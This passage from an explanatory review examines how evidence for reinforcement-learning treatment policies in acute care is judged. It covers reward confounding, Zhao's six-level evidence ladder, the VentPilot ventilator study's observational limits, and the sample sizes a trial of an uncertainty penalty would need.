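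Rhee attributes the fall to *reward-embedded confounding*, meaning that the reward mostly reflects how ill patients were on arrival and the evaluation counts part of that as the policy's benefit. But subtracting the same prediction from a patient's reward whichever drug the patient receives can't change which policy is better. If the evaluation were exact and its patient state contained all the information used in the prediction, a policy's advantage would stay the same. The fall must therefore have other sources. FQE may have fitted prognosis imperfectly, or the state may have left out useful information, since the prediction used 743 features and the state only 421. Training on a new reward also produces a different policy.

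For the three-month outcome, the adjusted reward also drops extra terms for death and excellent recovery, so removing prognosis was not the only change. The one-year comparison is less affected by this problem, and there the advantage vanished. Rhee estimates that the adjustment could have removed up to 27% of a real effect, which is too little to explain the loss of the whole advantage. Whatever the exact mechanism, the gain did not hold up under a change that should not have affected it. The algorithm was already conservative, so caution in training did not protect against this error.

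### From a score to a benefit

*The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (Zhao, 2026) arranges the evidence for a learned policy in six levels. The last column gives examples of these levels for a penalised dosing policy.

| Level | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Formulation | Does the problem match the clinical decision? | Doctors review the doses, time steps and reward |
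| Identification | Can the records support the comparison? | Researchers count records of rare doses and look for missing causes of treatment |
| Estimation | Does the policy improve expected outcomes? | Several estimators, each with its effective sample size |
| Stress testing | Does the result survive plausible changes? | Other hospitals, rewards and severity groups |
| Prospective study | Does the system help in practice? | A trial in which doctors use it |
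| Lifecycle | Does the benefit last? | Monitoring as patients and practice change |

Reaching a higher level doesn't make up for missing a lower one. Zhao finds that most acute-care studies learn from one or two databases and compare estimated values or agreement with doctors, which places them at the third level. The penalty studies fit this description. Those with simulators, such as POLAR, reach part of the fourth level, but few have dealt with hidden confounding, which belongs to the second. An uncertainty penalty addresses only one of the problems at the second level, thin coverage. Zhao therefore treats an algorithm's conservatism as evidence about its statistical behaviour, "not a certificate of clinical safety".

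VentPilot, a system that recommends ventilator settings, shows how large the step to the fifth level is. Its developers, from Seoul National University Hospital, the Mayo Clinic and two other institutions, published their results in the *Journal of Intensive Care* on 1 October 2026, and Nonalgorithmic's *VentPilot’s ventilator-free days were an association. What would make them a benefit?* (2026) discusses them. They trained VentPilot on 3,002 adults and tested it on the records of 283 others in Seoul and 1,011 at the Mayo Clinic. After weighting for recorded differences, patients whose care more closely resembled its recommendations had 5.0 more ventilator-free days in Seoul and 3.1 more at the Mayo Clinic. A separate analysis, FQE, also scored the system above the doctors.

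No patient was treated on VentPilot's advice, and its recommendations may be easier to match in patients who are already doing well. Suppose half of patients are stable and have 20 ventilator-free days whatever their settings, and the other half are unstable and have 10. If care matches the system's recommendations for 80% of stable patients and 40% of unstable ones, the matching patients average 16.7 days and the others 12.5. The system then appears to add more than four days although it has no effect. Weighting removes only the part of this difference that comes from patient characteristics in the records. The developers call for further clinical evaluation.

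Some studies of reinforcement learning in health are prospective. Zhao cites a test of automated propofol anaesthesia in human volunteers and the HeartSteps trials, which randomly varied the activity suggestions an app sent its users. *A Personalized Exercise Assistant Using Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Hegde and colleagues, 2026) reports a large randomised trial. Randomisation is easier to justify for exercise advice than for vasopressors, because one poor exercise suggestion does little harm. Zhao's review describes no trial that isolates the effect of an uncertainty penalty.

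Such a trial would randomly assign patients to the same system with or without the penalty. Suppose 40% of patients die without the penalty, and the penalty changes treatment for one patient in ten, lowering their mortality from 40% to 30%. Overall mortality would fall by one percentage point, and the trial would need about 37,500 patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A trial that enrolled only patients for whom the two versions disagreed would need about 350 in each group, from roughly 7,000 screened. A silent trial, in which the system runs on live data but doctors don't see its advice, could first measure how often the two versions disagree.
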